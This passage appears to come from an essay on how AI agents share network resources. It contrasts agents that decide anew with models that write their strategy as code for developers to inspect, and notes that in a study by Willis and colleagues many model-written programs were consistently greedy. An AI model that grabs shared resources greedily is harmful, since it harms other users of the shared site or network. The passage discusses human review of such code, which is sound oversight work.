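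An agent that chooses afresh can act on a message that no programmer anticipated, such as a notice that a site is struggling. A developer who prefers predictability can have the model write its strategy as code, as Willis and colleagues did, then read the code and reject it if it is too greedy. A fixed strategy isn't necessarily restrained, though. Many of the programs in that study were consistently greedy, whereas Jacobson wrote TCP's code to slow senders down.
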